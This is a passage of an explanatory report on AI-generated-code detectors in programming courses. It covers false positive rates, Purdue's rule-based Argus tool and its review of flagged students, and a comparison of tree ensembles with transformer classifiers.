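Some detectors often flag human code as machine-written. On the *Droid* test files, GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of human-written code, and the original *CoDet-M4* detector wrongly flagged 62%. After Orel and colleagues retrained the *CoDet-M4* detector on their own data, it wrongly flagged 4%.

Chauhan and Nur give the example of a one-line function, written by a person, that returns the first half of a sorted list. Their detector labelled it machine-written, which they attribute to its brevity and lack of comments. The detector also labelled a short GPT-4 function with two comments human-written. These examples reverse the usual pattern, in which comments suggest machine authorship, so a student can't avoid a false flag by following simple advice about comments.

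The best evidence from teaching comes from a C course at Purdue University. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks students by a suspicion score, which it calculates with weighted rules rather than a trained classifier. The rules flag C features that the course hasn't taught and odd comments, such as ones that name a language model. They also flag patterns in the history of saved versions, such as 30 or more new lines appearing at a rate of at least 15 a minute.

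In spring 2026, three members of staff independently reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores and anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment, then met to agree on each case. The work took each of them about eight hours, with a median of 1.5 minutes per student. They judged that 267 of the 584 students (45.7%) had used AI in ways they could pursue as misconduct.

Among the 150 highest scores, the reviewers found four cases without enough evidence of model use. Some students had pasted code and comments from the assignment description. Others consistently used features the course had not taught, which suggested earlier programming experience. The real number of errors is unknown because the reviewers saw the tool's indicators while deciding, and nobody knows for certain which students used a model.

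Supervised written exams give a more independent check on the reviewers' decisions. Flagged students averaged 61.9% and the others 73.5%, which supports those decisions for the group as a whole. Students flagged on only one assignment averaged 69.4%, much closer to the unflagged group. They may have used AI only once, or the group may include more false accusations.

Racovan and colleagues also ran the tool on submissions from 2020 and 2022, before such models were common, and the average scores were close to zero. They take this as a sign of few false positives. The number of students from those years who scored high enough to trigger a review would be a more direct measure, but they don't report it.

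A low error rate per file can still produce many false accusations over a semester. The course had 13 assignments. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of files and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest student gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹³, or 12%. In a class of 584 honest students, that's about 71 people. If errors cluster in students with an unusual style, fewer people are affected but each gets several flags, which can look more incriminating.

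An accused student has little evidence to offer in response. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary plagiarism, where an instructor can compare the copied program with its source. AI-written code has no public original. Purdue's version histories partly fill that gap by showing how a program was developed. A detector that examines only the finished file provides no such evidence, so its flag should at most lead to a conversation with the student.

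### Choosing between the two kinds of classifier

| Situation | Better starting point |
|---|---|
| Familiar languages and tasks, thousands of labelled files, a GPU | fine-tuned transformer |
| No GPU, or very many files to screen | boosted trees on whole-file features |
| Someone must explain each flag | shallow tree or a few clear rules |
| New languages or new kinds of project | test both, with thresholds from local human code |
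| New generators every few months | whichever the team can retrain and recheck on schedule |

Computing time matters most when the expected gain is small. On SemEval's human-or-machine task, the two-question decision tree with its added rules scored only 2.4 points below the fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B. The tree's whole pipeline ran in about two hours on an ordinary processor. Skurla and colleagues used about 1,140 GPU hours, though that covers many models and all three subtasks. On familiar code, however, the transformers' lead is often large enough to justify an hour or two of GPU time.

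A decision tree that uses the share of comment lines can give a reason that a student can check and dispute, which a transformer's logit can't. But the reason can still be wrong, and it shows students what to change to avoid detection next time. *Same Same But Different* (2025), a study of plagiarism detection, lists limited explainability among the open problems of machine-learning methods. It also notes that educators need to trace a result to particular fragments of code, which neither kind of classifier does well.

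Retraining a tree ensemble usually takes minutes, but collecting fresh code from new models takes as much work for a tree ensemble as for a transformer. How urgently a detector needs retraining varies. When *From Tokens to Files* tested detectors on code from four generators absent from training, macro-F1 at the 1% threshold fell from 72.2 to 64.9 for CodeBERT and from 74.7 to 68.5 for UniXcoder, but only from 82.9 to 80.9 for DroidDetect. The test included no classifier on hand-made features, so it doesn't show whether tree ensembles degrade faster.

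Their study did combine the two approaches, feeding 88 block-level features, most of them based on language models' token predictions, to boosted trees instead of a small neural network. AUC was nearly the same (0.847 against 0.853), but at a 1% false positive rate the trees caught 41% of AI-involved files and the network 48%. A team that wants few false accusations should compare detectors at a similarly low false positive rate.

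Expected shift is the hardest factor to judge from published results, but a university can measure it. The university can collect 2,500 student submissions from before 2022, in the programming languages it teaches, and set each candidate detector's threshold to flag 25 of them. It can then have several current models solve the same assignments and count how many of their answers each detector flags.
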